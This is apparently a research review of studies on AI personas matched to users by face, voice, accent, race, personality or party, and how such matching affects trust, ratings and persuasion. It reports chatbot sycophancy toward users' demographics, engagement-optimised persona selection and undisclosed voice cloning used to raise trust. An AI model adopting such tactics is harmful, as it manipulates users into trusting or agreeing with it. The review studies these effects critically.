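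The user picks a persona, and in the third stage the chatbot continues the conversation as that character, drawing on the invented story when it seems relevant. Oh and colleagues let users choose partly because a short chat may not reveal which persona would suit them best. The design avoids most of the errors described above because it relies on what people say about themselves and gives them the final decision. A less open system could run the second and third stages on a profile it had inferred without asking.

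Developers can also adjust a persona's personality without giving it a biography. *Vibe Check* (Rahman and Desai, 2026) used instructions that set five personality traits, including extraversion and agreeableness, to low, medium or high. Each of 150 people planned a trip with one of the three resulting assistants. The medium version got the best ratings, and people found it significantly more intelligent and likeable than either extreme. A system that tries to match a user's traits but exaggerates them may therefore put the user off.

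A system that speaks can adapt both its words and its voice. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026), a benchmark for speech models, includes instructions to choose a style based on how old the speaker sounds, for example a formal one for adults. A speech synthesiser then reads the words in whichever voice the developer selects. Synthesisers can produce accents with little difficulty. Bartelds and colleagues made their test recordings with commercial synthesis software, and human listeners identified the intended accent in 19 of 25 judgements. The software produced accents better than most of the voice systems in the experiment recognised them. For an avatar, an image generator can create a face from a written description or a reference photograph, and animation software can then match its lips to the speech.

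### Selection

A system can start tailoring its persona to users even if nobody instructed it to. Suppose a shopping website has ten versions of its assistant, and software shows each visitor the version that has kept similar visitors talking longest. If people talk longer with an assistant like themselves, the software will learn to show them one. It may do this without ever storing a label such as "woman" or "over 60".

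Training a model on people's approval can also teach it to adapt its writing to who the user is. Developers often show people two replies, ask which is better, and adjust the model to produce more replies like the preferred one. If teenagers prefer slang and pensioners prefer full sentences, a model can earn more approval by picking up on clues to the user's age and writing accordingly.

Parts of this process have been observed separately. Chen and colleagues cite earlier evidence of sycophancy, in which a chatbot tells people what they probably want to hear given their politics or demographics. In Oh and colleagues' study, people were somewhat keener to talk again when their persona scored higher for fit (a correlation of 0.37), so a company that rewarded return visits would also have rewarded fit. But nobody has yet confirmed the prediction that approval training makes a chatbot invent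 a shared background.

Unplanned differences between groups can also be very small. Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) added questions about salaries, benefits, law, medicine and politics to the end of real conversations. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between demographic groups, the largest gap between groups averaged $342, while the gap between individual conversations could reach $20,000. The topic of the conversation predicted the advice much better than the user's demographic group did. These were differences in advice, so a chatbot's manner or claimed background might vary more or less.

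Developers sometimes specify the tailoring in a place where few people would look for it. *ParaS2S* (2025) contains a scoring guide for speech models that reserves its top mark for replies that reflect the user's age, gender or speaking style, for example by using trendy slang with a young user. A model trained to score well on this guide would adapt to its users even if its operating instructions never mentioned doing so, and an auditor who read only those instructions would miss it.

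### When the guess is wrong

A wrong guess about a user can do more harm than no guess. One man in Chen and colleagues' study kept getting suggestions for dresses, apparently because the chatbot had misidentified him as a woman. A female participant got better answers after setting her gender to male, which she said made her sad. Ten of the 19 participants linked their trust in the chatbot to whether its assumptions about them were accurate.

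Stereotypes can skew both the system's guess about who the user is and the persona it writes. Rahman and Desai cite research in which models playing assigned characters drifted toward gendered occupations, repeatedly giving women jobs as graphic designers or illustrators. A female engineer could therefore be given a persona built for a man or, if the system guessed her gender correctly, one with a job and interests unrelated to hers.

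Tests on users may not reveal that matching an assistant's persona to a guessed identity makes it worse for some groups. In Zaman and Garimella's data, the model got gender right for about three-quarters of people, but women, who made up a third of the group, accounted for about 70% of the failures. If matching pleased most of the people whose gender the model guessed correctly, average approval could rise even while many of the women found the assistant worse than before. A company that looked only at the average would then keep the matching.

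## Does a face or voice like the user's own win more trust?

A face or voice like the user's own often wins more trust, but usually only slightly more, and mostly when people have little other information to judge by. Synthetic faces and voices are well suited to testing this because researchers can make them resemble each participant while keeping the words the same, which they could never quite do with human doctors and salespeople.

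### Candidates with the voter's face

Well before modern image generators, Bailenson, Iyengar and colleagues blended voters' photographs into portraits of politicians (*Facial similarity between voters and candidates causes influence*, 2008). More than 1,000 people across the United States took part in their three studies, each tied to a different election.

Morphing software starts from matching points on two photographs, such as the corners of the eyes and the edge of the jaw. It moves both sets of points to positions in between and then mixes the colours. The proportions of the mix determine which face dominates. In the study of the 2004 presidential election, the portraits were 60% candidate and 40% voter. That left George W. Bush and John Kerry easy to recognise, and participants did not notice their own features.

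The comparison portrait was also a blend, made with another voter's face. Morphing smooths skin and evens out features, which can make almost any face more attractive. If the team had used an unblended portrait for comparison, they could not have told whether people preferred a face because it resembled their own or because morphing had made it more attractive.

Facial similarity had its clearest effect in a study of the 2006 race for governor of Florida. Participants came from all over the country, and few knew the candidates, Charlie Crist and Jim Davis. They strongly preferred the candidate whose face had been blended with their own. In the Bush–Kerry study, held a week before the vote, strong partisans were unmoved, while independents and weak partisans leaned toward the candidate who looked like them. The third study used possible candidates for 2008 and compared the effects of facial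 similarity, party and policy. Party and policy mattered far more, though resemblance still helped candidates whom participants didn't know.

An AI persona is closer to the unknown governor than to Bush or Kerry because users have no history with its face, so resembling the user should help it more than it would help a familiar politician. But voters in these studies were comparing candidates, and a small advantage can settle a close comparison. Someone talking to a single avatar has nobody to compare it with. The studies also measured evaluations and stated preferences, not actual votes.

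### A virtual clinician of the patient's own race

Matching a character to the user's race creates a much cruder resemblance than matching facial features, but it is easier because a developer needs only a few ready-made characters. Cooks, Duke and colleagues (2022), in *Telehealth and racial disparities in colorectal cancer screening*, tested racial matching with ALEX, an animated clinician in a digital examination room. They recruited 2,267 Americans aged 50 to 73 who were overdue for bowel cancer screening, and analysed the answers of 2,079. All participants identified as Black or White.

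Each participant saw a randomly assigned version of ALEX, which was Black or White, male or female, and interactive or static. The interactive version spoke, asked questions with a fixed set of answers to choose from, and adjusted its advice to the replies. The static version gave the same information as text with still photographs. Afterwards, participants rated ALEX's credibility and attractiveness, and said whether the information seemed customised to them and whether they would talk to their own clinician about a home stool test.

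Matching ALEX's race to the participant's had a more positive effect on ratings among Black participants than among White ones. Converted to odds ratios, its effect on higher ratings was about 1.6 times as large for relevance and 1.75 times as large for credibility. But this difference could appear even if matching did nothing for Black participants, as long as White participants rated the White clinician lower than the Black one. Something similar happened with attractiveness, where both Black and White participants found the Black ALEX more attractive. Some of the apparent benefit of matching may therefore have been a general preference for one of the characters.

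The effect on people's plans to ask about screening was weaker. Among Black participants, the odds of a stronger intention to ask were 1.13 times as high with a Black ALEX as with a White one (95% interval 0.81 to 1.57). White participants' intentions were also slightly stronger with the Black ALEX. The difference between the groups favoured matching for Black participants but was not statistically significant (p = 0.10; chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten).

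Cooks and colleagues suggest that matching might raise intentions to get screened indirectly, by making ALEX more credible and its advice more relevant. People who rated credibility and relevance higher also reported stronger intentions. But participants answered all the questions in one sitting, and someone already inclined to get screened may rate everything about the clinician who recommends it more favorably.

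### A chatbot with the participant's own voice

A clone of the listener's voice can resemble them far more closely than a character chosen by race. In *Dynamic Voice Clones Elicit Consumer Trust* (2022), Schanke, Burtch and Ray tested whether people would trust a chatbot that spoke in their own voice. The team later extended the work in a journal paper, *Digital Lyrebirds*.

Participants first rang a free telephone number and read a consent statement aloud. For those assigned to hear a clone of their own voice, software created it from this short recording. An encoder reduced the voice to a voiceprint, a list of numbers that captures its character. A synthesiser combined the voiceprint with new text to produce a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the speech has at each pitch over time. A third program converted the spectrogram into sound. By the time these participants opened the game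 on their computers, the chatbot could speak to them in a version of their own voice.

The game was a variant of the investment game, which economists use to measure trust. According to Eyal Zamir, a legal scholar who reviewed the journal paper for Jotwell, the participant could keep $1.25 or hand it to a partner. The partner could then take $3.50 and leave the participant with nothing, or roll a die. If the partner rolled, the partner got $2.50 whatever the number, and the participant got nothing on a one and $3.50 on any other number.

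If the partner rolls, the participant wins five-sixths of $3.50 on average, or about $2.92. Someone who cared only about their average winnings should hand over the money if they thought the chance of a roll was above 43%. Before deciding, many participants received a message from the partner, usually a promise to roll. The partner was always a computer, and in the 2022 experiment it always kept its word. The game measured people's willingness to take a chance on the chatbot.

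The 2022 experiment had 1,118 participants from the United States and Canada, divided unevenly among seven groups. More than half received no message. The others received a written message or heard one in either a default male voice or a clone of their own voice, and the team told some groups that their partner was an AI. Overall, 75.4% of participants chose to play. The highest figure was 89.5%, among the 115 who heard the clone and knew their partner was an AI. This was higher than in the groups that heard the default voice, and the difference was significant at the usual 5% level before correction for the number of comparisons, but not after.

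A written message worked about as well as the clone, so the default voice may have reduced trust, rather than the clone increasing it. The default voice was also male, while more than 40% of the participants were women. For them, the clone changed the speaker's sex as well as how closely the voice resembled their own.

*Digital Lyrebirds* used a fairer comparison, a randomly chosen voice, and again found that significantly more people trusted the clone of their own voice. This comparison also helps address the possibility that a clone wins trust simply by sounding polished. *Voice "Cloning" is Style Transfer* found that listeners trust cloned voices more than the original recordings, perhaps because cloning can smooth a speaker's cadence and weaken an accent. In a follow-up to the 2022 experiment, with 666 people, the random voices were also synthetic copies of real speakers, made from strangers'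 voiceprints.

To examine why the clone worked, Schanke and colleagues also used that follow-up to measure four acoustic features of each participant's recording and of the chatbot's voice, including pitch and small irregularities in the sound. The closer the two voices were, the more likely the participant was to play. Survey answers described in another summary of *Dynamic Voice Clones Elicit Consumer Trust* suggest that people who heard the clone pictured the chatbot as demographically similar to themselves. *Digital Lyrebirds* likewise attributes at least part of the effect to a sense of similarity. A persuader may therefore be able to get much of the same effect without a clone, by using a voice that roughly matches the user's age, sex and region.

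Telling people that they faced an AI did not noticeably weaken the clone's effect. In the 2022 experiment, about 75% of people chose to play whether or not they had been told. Schanke and colleagues caution that the clones were made from telephone recordings and sounded rough. Many participants may therefore have guessed that they were hearing a machine before anyone told them. More importantly, Zamir points out that participants learned that their partner was a bot, but not that the bot was imitating them. A warning about the imitation might have made them more careful, but these experiments did not test one.

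*Digital Lyrebirds* reports that the clone's advantage grew as the sound became clearer, and the 2022 study used a cloning method published in 2018, so a current system might have a larger effect. Or it might be good enough for people to recognise their own voice, which they might dislike.

### Voices that only sound similar

Natural voices can show whether partial resemblance is enough to win trust, because few people would mistake another person's natural voice for their own. In *AI-determined similarity increases likability and trustworthiness of human voices*, Jaggy, Schwan and Meyerhoff (2025) ran five online experiments with German participants and recordings of real German speakers.

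They compared voices using voiceprints of 256 numbers each. The similarity between two voiceprints can range from −1 to 1. Before relying on this measure, the team checked it against listeners' ratings. In the first experiment, 94 people listened to pairs of male voices for up to five seconds each and rated how different they sounded. For a typical participant, the correlation between the computed similarity and their judgement was 0.37. In the second experiment, people who rated the same pairs twice were only moderately consistent (0.57), so no measure could have predicted their answers very closely.

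The correlation dropped to 0.11 when people compared strangers' voices with their own. Hearing a recording of themselves first, rather than relying on memory, made no significant difference. They also gave lower similarity ratings overall than people had given to pairs of strangers' voices. Jaggy and colleagues suggest that people may like to think of their voice as unique, or may know it so well that small differences stand out.

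In the fifth experiment, 93 people each rated 100 speakers of their own sex for likability and trustworthiness. Voices more like the listener's own scored higher on both. The typical correlations were 0.15 for likability and 0.16 for trustworthiness, so similarity accounted for roughly 2% of the variation in one person's ratings. Ratings rose more steeply with similarity among the most similar voices. Since people in the third experiment were so poor at judging which voices resembled theirs, listeners probably don't need to notice a resemblance to respond to it. *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026) cites earlier research in which synthetic voices similar to the listener's made robots more likable, whether or not the listener was aware of the similarity.

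These ratings had no consequences for the people giving them. The University of Cincinnati's *AI can clone your voice. Why that's powerful — and dangerous* describes research by Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher, on voices in settings where money was at stake. She concentrated on timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices at the same pitch and volume. Her team first analysed more than 7,000 pitches from 14 seasons of *Shark Tank*, an American television programme on which entrepreneurs ask investors for money, and found that entrepreneurs did better with investors whose voices resembled theirs. The programme airs only about a hundred pitches a season, so the team probably counted each pitch once for every investor who heard it.

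The team also studied Kickstarter, a crowdfunding website. They could not record the people who gave money there, so they measured how close each speaker's voice was to the average voice, on the theory that an average voice sounds familiar to more people. Hyun's dissertation *A Threat or a Promise?* (2023), which contains an earlier version of the research, reports that among 2,791 campaigns, those with a more average voice raised more money and succeeded more often. The advantage shrank when Kickstarter's staff had endorsed the campaign. Like the results for well-known politicians, this suggests that resemblance counts for less when people have better evidence.

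Jaggy and colleagues tested average voices directly in their fourth experiment, with 98 raters, and found no effect on likability and a negligible one on trustworthiness. This does not strictly contradict the Kickstarter finding, since the raters judged short German clips and the Kickstarter data came from American fundraising. The Kickstarter data are also observational. Speakers with unusual voices may differ from others in their accent, their microphone or the kind of product they sell, and any of these could affect how much they raise.

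Hyun's laboratory studies are better evidence of cause and effect. Participants heard recommendations from human or AI-generated voices, and were more likely to trust and accept them when the voice resembled their own. In an interview for Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026), Hyun said that the team had controlled for gender and pitch, so shared gender alone does not explain the result. Hyun also said that none of the AI voices exactly copied the participant's, and that a closer match might feel creepy, especially if people learned that a company had done it on purpose. The clones in the investment game were closer copies and participants still trusted them, but the clones were rough enough that participants may not have recognised themselves.

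### Accent against expertise

A speaker who shares the listener's accent can seem more knowledgeable than one who is likely to know the subject better. Dahlbäck, Wang, Nass and Alwin showed this in *Similarity is more important than expertise* (2007), an experiment with 96 Americans and Swedes. Participants listened to tourist information in English about an American or a Swedish city, spoken in an American or a Swedish accent. They judged the speaker who shared their own accent to be more knowledgeable, even about a city in the other country, which a speaker with that country's accent might be expected to know better.

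This looks like a mistake by the listeners, and a company could exploit it. A travel assistant with the customer's own accent might seem better informed than one that sounds local to the destination. But the participants had no trip to plan and lost nothing if they were wrong. Familiar accents are also easier to follow, so people may have been responding to the speaker's clarity. In the HIV-prevention programmes discussed earlier, experts generally changed more behaviour than laypeople, which suggests that expertise can count for more when the advice is about something serious.

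### Movements copied after a delay

An animated character can also resemble a user in how it moves. People in conversation tend to copy each other's posture and gestures, and psychologists had found that a person who does so discreetly makes a better impression. In *Digital Chameleons* (2005), Bailenson and Yee tested whether software could do the same. In virtual reality headsets, 69 students listened to a computer-controlled character argue for a campus security rule requiring students to carry their identity cards at all times.

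The character repeated some students' own head movements four seconds later, while for others it played back movements recorded from an earlier participant. Both versions therefore moved like a person, but only the first copied the student in front of it. Few students noticed the copying, but those whose movements were copied agreed more with the proposal and rated the character more favourably.

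Software can easily mimic a user's head movements because the headset already tracks them. It needs no profile of the user and no guess about age, sex or background, so it avoids most of the errors that come with inferring who somebody is.

Later results have been weaker. In *Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations*, Hale and Hamilton (2016) had virtual characters copy people's head and upper-body movements after one or three seconds. Across two experiments, mimicry had at most a weak effect on rapport and no reliable effect on trust. Unlike in the 2005 study, participants took turns describing pictures with the character instead of listening to an argument, and the delays were shorter. Perhaps mimicry helps a character more when it is making an argument than when it is chatting. But a developer would find it hard to rely on an effect that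 depends on such details, and the 2005 study, with only 69 students, is thin support for it.

### When the voice runs against a stereotype

These studies all concern whether the source resembles the listener. People also have expectations about who should hold which views, and a persona that closely matches the listener can still violate them. Researchers at Brigham Young University tested this in *The Sound of Persuasion*, in which 4,300 people spoke by telephone with an AI that tried to change their minds about an assigned political topic. The researchers randomly assigned the AI a male-sounding or female-sounding voice and gave it the same instructions in both cases.

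This question is hard to study with human persuaders, because men and women tend to argue differently as well as sound different. Here the AI's voice could change while its instructions stayed the same. But it was responding to live conversation, so if people reacted differently to a woman's voice, the AI's replies would differ too. Those differences would still result from the voice, though not from its sound alone.

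Overall, male and female voices were equally persuasive. But female voices, unlike male ones, were less persuasive when they took a political position that ran against gender stereotypes. A system that gave every woman a female-sounding agent, on the theory that similarity persuades, could therefore be less persuasive on some topics. This could go unnoticed, because results averaged over all topics would show no difference between the voices.

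The experiment did not vary similarity itself, so it cannot rule out that women respond better to women's voices on some subjects. But it was several times larger than most experiments on matching, and it measured persuasion on political questions instead of first impressions. A developer choosing a voice would have to consider what the agent will argue as well as who is listening.

### Ratings, money, opinions and behaviour

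The findings look less uniform when sorted by what the researchers measured.

| Outcome | Study | What resembled the participant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Jaggy and colleagues | A stranger's natural voice | Slightly more likable and trustworthy |
| Rating | Dahlbäck and colleagues | Accent | Speaker seemed more knowledgeable |
| Rating | Cooks and colleagues | Virtual clinician's race | Matching raised relevance and credibility more for Black than for White participants |
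| Money entrusted | *Digital Lyrebirds* | Clone of the participant's voice | More people handed over $1.25 |
| Opinion | Bailenson and colleagues | Candidate's face | Preference shifted, mainly for unfamiliar candidates and among weak partisans |
| Opinion | Bailenson and Yee | Head movements | More agreement with a campus rule |
| Intention | Cooks and colleagues | Virtual clinician's race | No clear effect on plans to discuss screening |
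| Behaviour | Hyun | Closeness to an average voice | More money raised, but not in an experiment |

Ratings are the most commonly measured outcome and the easiest to shift. The investment game is stronger evidence because people risked real money, but they risked only $1.25, on a partner they knew nothing about and would never meet again. A bank's customers, by contrast, can read reviews, compare prices and remember how the bank treated them in the past. The Kickstarter data record real spending, but the speakers were human and were not randomly assigned.

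Matching changed what patients did in the Oakland clinic but not their ratings, while with ALEX it affected ratings but had no clear effect on intentions. This may be because the Oakland patients could talk freely with their doctors, whereas ALEX could only ask questions with fixed answers. A character built on a current language model could hold a real conversation, so matching might have more effect on how users respond to its advice than it did with ALEX.

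## Does matching a user's personality, style or group change what they decide?

Current chatbots can adopt a user's personality, writing style or politics. Experiments have found little reliable effect of this matching on what people decide, although it sometimes makes them rate the AI more highly. But most were too small or too short to rule out a modest effect. The experiments also left out the most obvious design, a chatbot that openly claims to share the user's background and then tries to change a decision.

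### Style against arguments

The stock-ranking experiment by Rahman and colleagues separates these influences best, because it varied the AI's style and arguments independently and kept nearly everything else the same. Every participant talked to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which argued for one of the six orderings of the three stocks. The software assigned these orderings in rotation, regardless of what participants preferred.

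The AI also worked through the same six steps with everyone. It announced its ranking and asked why the participant favoured their top stock. It then defended its first choice, compared it with its second, compared the second with the third, went over its criteria and summed up. It could use only facts that participants could see on the screen. It had instructions to remind people that the decision was theirs and not to ask them to change their ranking.

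The team used a 20-question personality test to match the AI's style to each participant. They sorted the person's score on each of five traits into low, medium or high. Each level had its own writing instructions, such as how long replies should be, what tone to use and how much to hedge. Participants without a matched style read flat, plain statements. To tailor its arguments, the AI had to link every reply to at least one fact about the participant's life.

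This produced four groups of 60 people. The published totals imply that the following shares of each group changed their ranking.

| AI's style | General arguments | Arguments tied to the person's life |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 26.7% | 55.0% |
| Matched to personality | 43.3% | 63.3% |

Overall, a matched style raised the share from 40.8% to 53.3%, but this increase was not statistically significant after correction. Tailored arguments had about twice the effect.

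Even if the style effect is real, it may not have been persuasion. The team measured the distance between each participant's ranking and the AI's by adding up how many places each stock would have to move for the two to match. Identical rankings score 0, and the largest possible distance is 4. On average, people with a style-matched AI ended up 1.22 points closer to its ranking, and people with a plain one 1.25 points closer. Matching style may therefore have made people more inclined to rearrange their stocks without making them more inclined to take the AI's advice. The distance shrank by 1.48 points with tailored arguments and by 0.98 without them.

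Tailored arguments changed how participants ranked three stocks, which the team had chosen for being comparable, but did not detectably change how willing they were to buy them. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to invest in each stock. After the conversation, these ratings had shifted in favour of the AI's top stock over its bottom one by 27.6 points with tailored arguments and 27.4 points without them.

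With 120 people on each side of the comparison, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.37 standard deviations, or about 18 percentage points in the share who changed their ranking. The observed style difference was 12.5 points. If that were the true effect, an experiment of this size would miss it about half the time, and more often after the correction.

### Extraverts, introverts and donors

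The idea that a machine should share its user's personality goes back at least to Clifford Nass and Kwan Min Lee, who tested it with synthetic voices around 2000. According to Rahman and Desai, extraverted users preferred a voice that sounded extraverted, though the effect was weaker when the computer used text.

Later results were mixed. Shumanov and Johnson found that customers were more engaged and more willing to buy when a customer service agent was about as extraverted as they were. But Isbister and Nass found that people preferred a character whose personality complemented their own, and Spagnolli and colleagues found no benefit from matching a health assistant's personality to the user's. In a study by Ruijten, matching improved people's ratings of an interactive system without making it more persuasive.

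In Rahman and Desai's own trip-planning experiment, people also rated an assistant higher the closer its personality was to theirs, measured as the straight-line distance between their scores on five traits. But each of the three assistants was set to a single level across all five traits. Since most people are not extreme on every trait, a close match may often have meant having the medium assistant, which was popular. The experiment did not measure persuasion.

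Eder, Lechner and Jakesch report a much larger experiment in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*. They had 1,000 people in Britain talk to GPT-5 for three to five minutes about one of five topics, such as higher taxes on the rich or spending on space exploration. They randomly assigned the AI to be extraverted or introverted, and to argue for or against. Participants answered four questions about the topic before and after the conversation. The extraverted AI shifted their opinions toward its side by 0.198 points on a five-point scale, and the introverted AI by 0.200. The participants' own level of extraversion made no detectable difference.

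Personality affected the ratings, but not as the similarity theory predicts. Introverts and extraverts rated the extraverted AI about equally, but introverts rated the introverted AI lower than extraverts did on competence, trust, warmth and satisfaction. Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts may find it harder to keep a conversation going when their partner is quiet too. People may also have become used to outgoing chatbots.

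Participants seemed to be poor judges of what persuaded them. They rated the opinion-sharing AIs as more persuasive, although these changed opinions the least. Some of the difference in opinion change would probably appear whatever the AI said. People's answers vary a little each time they are asked, so someone who gives an unusually critical answer at first tends to give a milder one later. If that person has just talked to an AI arguing the other side, this drift looks like persuasion. The experiment had no group that answered the questions twice without a conversation in between, so there is no way to tell how much of the change was drift.

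In Rahman and colleagues' study of investors, the more people had disagreed with the AI at first, the further they moved toward its ranking, even though they rated its advice as less correct. But people who started further away also had more room to move. When the team measured each person's movement as a fraction of the available distance, the starting point no longer mattered.

Eder and colleagues studied 1,000 people, which let them detect smaller effects than the stock experiment. They had planned to detect differences of about 0.2 standard deviations. Their result makes it unlikely that matching extraversion has a sizeable effect, at least in one short conversation. Matching other traits, such as agreeableness, might have a different effect.

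Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, examined the more basic question of whether a chatbot's personality affects decisions at all. They had 360 people in the EU and Britain chat for three minutes with a chatbot raising money for an invented wildlife charity. The chatbot was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational, which gave eight combinations. Each participant then said how much of a virtual €10 they would give. The amounts did not differ significantly between the eight chatbots (p = 0.07).

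People donated slightly more to pessimistic chatbots than to optimistic ones, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance and explained only about 1% of the variation in donations. They trusted the pessimistic chatbots less and considered them less competent. Yet across all participants, each extra point of trust was associated with about €0.97 more in donations. A charity that saw only this correlation might choose a more cheerful chatbot to win trust, and could end up raising less money.

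Genç and colleagues could not have detected an effect of matching in this experiment because they never matched the chatbot to the user. If optimists gave more when asked by optimistic chatbots, and pessimists when asked by pessimistic ones, the two effects could cancel out in the averages. The message also changed with the personality, as rational chatbots cited statistics, emotional ones told personal stories and pessimistic ones dwelt on loss and death. Nobody gave away real money, and with about 45 people per chatbot, the team could reliably detect only medium or larger differences.

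### Partisan role-play

People might expect a shared political identity to matter more than a shared personality, especially on divisive issues. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model is more persuasive when it writes like a member of the reader's party. They studied 4,955 Americans, with nearly equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats.

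Most participants read three messages of under 200 words, one each on vaccine mandates, whether American elections are rigged and deporting illegal immigrants. GPT-4 wrote some messages as a Democrat, some as a Republican and some with no assigned role, and political consultants wrote others. A control group read nothing. Everyone then reported how much they agreed with each position, and the team converted their answers to a 100-point scale.

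On average across the three issues, messages in the voice of the reader's own party had no significant advantage. Compared with messages in the other party's voice, they were 1.71 points more persuasive when arguing for a position and 0.58 points more persuasive when arguing against it. Compared with messages written without role-play, they were 1.23 points more persuasive when arguing for a position and 1.28 points less persuasive when arguing against it. The reported p-values imply a margin of error of about two points either way. The experiment therefore makes a large average benefit unlikely, but it could have missed a benefit of two or three points.

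The results for individual messages vary more. In this table, a positive number means the version in the voice of the reader's own party was more persuasive than the alternative.

| What the message argued | Own party against other party | Own party against no role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Elections are rigged | +4.26 | +2.55 |
| Elections are not rigged | −0.55 | −2.44 |
| Deportations are a good solution | +1.21 | +1.48 |
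| Deportations are not a good solution | −1.41 | −1.06 |
| Vaccine mandates are not a good response | +3.69 | −0.33 |
| Vaccine mandates are a good response | −0.34 | −0.34 |

Only two of these differences remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Readers found the case against vaccine mandates and the claim that elections are rigged more persuasive in their own party's voice than in the other party's. Both positions are associated with the American right.

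On vaccines, the own-party version beat the other party's version but did no better than GPT-4 with no role. The gap arose because the other party's version did badly, so a campaign could have avoided the loss by leaving the persona out. On rigged elections, the own-party version beat the version with no role by 2.55 points, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction. The team used only three messages for each combination of writer and position, so one unusually good or bad text might explain an exception.

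Participants also correctly identified the party that GPT-4 was imitating only 46% of the time. One likely reason is that its instructions were to adopt a partisan's language and beliefs but avoid giving away its party. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that GPT-4's picture of what partisans believe may have been inaccurate or stereotyped. They collected their data in late 2023, and a current model might be more convincing.

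Under the same instructions, GPT-4 had to choose arguments that a member of the party would find persuasive. The experiment therefore changed both the message and its source, so even if the own-party version had been clearly more persuasive, the experiment could not have shown which change was responsible. The result also provides little evidence about how persuasive a persona would be if it introduced itself as a fellow Republican. Hackenburg and colleagues point to earlier evidence that open party cues are highly persuasive, and expect that a real influence campaign might use them.

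### A chatbot with the same worries

In the in-group persona trial by Oh and colleagues, the chatbot openly claimed to have lived through the same career worries as the user, but it did not try to persuade anyone to adopt a position.

People rated how relevant each chatbot was to them on a seven-point scale. The chatbot that told a detailed story about the same problem averaged 5.75, compared with 4.19 for the plain chatbot and 4.24 for the one that made generic remarks about its own feelings. Average ratings for a sense of having a bond with the chatbot were 4.26, 2.89 and 3.25 respectively. Generic remarks therefore raised the ratings only a little and the detailed story raised them more, though its bond rating was still only just above the middle of the scale.

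In the conversation logs, users revealed something deeply personal in 62% of their replies right after the chatbot with the invented life had done so, compared with 25% after its other messages. The persona may have encouraged users to confide, but the chatbot may also have told its stories mainly when the conversation was already personal.

Its users did not disclose more overall, either. GPT-4o scored each message for personal disclosure from 0 to 3. Their messages averaged 0.78, compared with 0.90 for users of the plain chatbot and 1.11 for users of the one that made generic remarks. The persona may still have influenced when people opened up.

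To find out whether the persona changes decisions, researchers would have to make the chatbot recommend something specific, such as applying for a particular course, and count how many people did it. Measuring rapport is a poor substitute, because ratings and decisions diverged in both the Oakland clinic and the stock experiment.

### Models that persuade other models

Simulated conversations between language models are weak evidence about people. Researchers could cheaply test thousands of pairings by having one model try to persuade another that plays a person of a certain age, party or personality. The second model is given a description, such as an introverted Republican nurse, and generates a likely reply. Its training text includes a great deal about how people favour others like themselves, so its replies may simply reproduce the theory under test. It also has no money, habits or reputation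 at stake, and its change of mind consists only of text.

Simulated groups can also be more uniform than real ones. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which training on human feedback pushed models toward the most common view within a group, so that simulated Republicans would disagree with each other less than real Republicans do. Rahman and Desai cite another study in which models asked to play people with unusual combinations of traits played stereotypes instead. A persona that persuades these simulated listeners may not persuade the real people they stand for.

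Simulated users may not react as real people do. Real introverts thought less of the introverted AI than extraverts did, but a simulated introvert might well have liked it if the simulation reflected the theory that people prefer personalities like their own. Simulations are more useful for checking that a chatbot follows its instructions. Eder and colleagues used them this way before drawing conclusions from their experiment, and GPT-5 correctly identified the AI's personality in 47 of 50 simulated conversations.

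### Possible reasons for the weak results

Matching may have had little effect because people hardly noticed it. In the stock experiment, when the team matched the AI's style to participants' own, their ratings of how well the styles fitted rose only from 4.72 to 5.23 out of seven. When the team tailored the AI's arguments, ratings of how well it fitted participants' personal situation rose from 3.39 to 5.57. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that this difference makes the comparison between the two methods uneven. A more obvious imitation of the user's style might have had more effect, or it might have seemed like mockery.

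But people did notice some of the personalities that made little or no difference to their decisions. Eder and colleagues' participants rated the extraverted AI as warmer than the introverted one (3.42 against 3.03 out of five), yet both shifted opinions by the same amount. In a separate check by Genç and colleagues, 89% of people correctly identified whether a chatbot was optimistic or pessimistic, but the chatbot's personality still made little difference to donations. The experiments with natural voices also suggested that people may not need to notice a resemblance to be influenced by it.

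Another possibility is that the source adds little when the arguments are good. GPT-4 without any role was two to three points more persuasive overall than the political consultants, but all eight consultants were Democrats and GPT-4's advantage appeared only on messages associated with the right. In the stock experiment, arguments tied to people's lives changed more rankings than a matched style did, even though the facts were the same. This fits Chaiken's finding that a likable communicator matters most to people with little stake in an issue, who pay less attention to the arguments.

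If this explanation is right, matching might still work where the user has few arguments to weigh. The investors had charts, financial figures and written cases for and against each company throughout. Someone who asks a chatbot to recommend a plumber has much less to go on, and might rely more on who seems to be giving the advice. None of these experiments tested a choice like that.

An average effect can also be close to zero because opposite reactions cancel out. In Qi and colleagues' study, for example, novice and knowledgeable shoppers reacted in opposite ways to similar salespeople. Rahman and colleagues checked for a similar split between less and more experienced investors. The less experienced felt more influenced by the AI, but the team found no reliable difference in how style matching affected the two groups. With 88 people in the more experienced group, they could have detected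 only a large difference.

Finally, the conversations may have been too short. Genç and colleagues gave participants three minutes with the chatbot, Eder and colleagues gave them up to five, and the investors had up to ten. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants had no conversation. Ten minutes was long enough for tailored arguments to change rankings, but a sense of kinship with a chatbot might take longer to develop.

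A field experiment on Agnes AI, a chatbot platform based in Singapore, suggests that personas can have delayed effects. The experiment, reported in *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), randomly gave 9,586 new users either a warm, empathetic persona or a neutral, businesslike one for 18 days, with the same underlying model. Over the whole period, users with the warm persona exchanged 24.2% more messages with the chatbot and started 8.1% more sessions, and the effect on sessions grew over time.

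The delay was clearest among people who had first come to the platform to get a task done. In their first session, the warm persona had no significant effect on how they used the chatbot. Afterwards, those with the warm persona came back for 12.2% more sessions than those with the neutral one. A one-conversation experiment would have missed this. Li and colleagues did not match the persona to the user, and they measured how much people used the chatbot, not whether it changed their minds or whether they followed its advice.

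## How much does tailoring the message add to AI persuasion?

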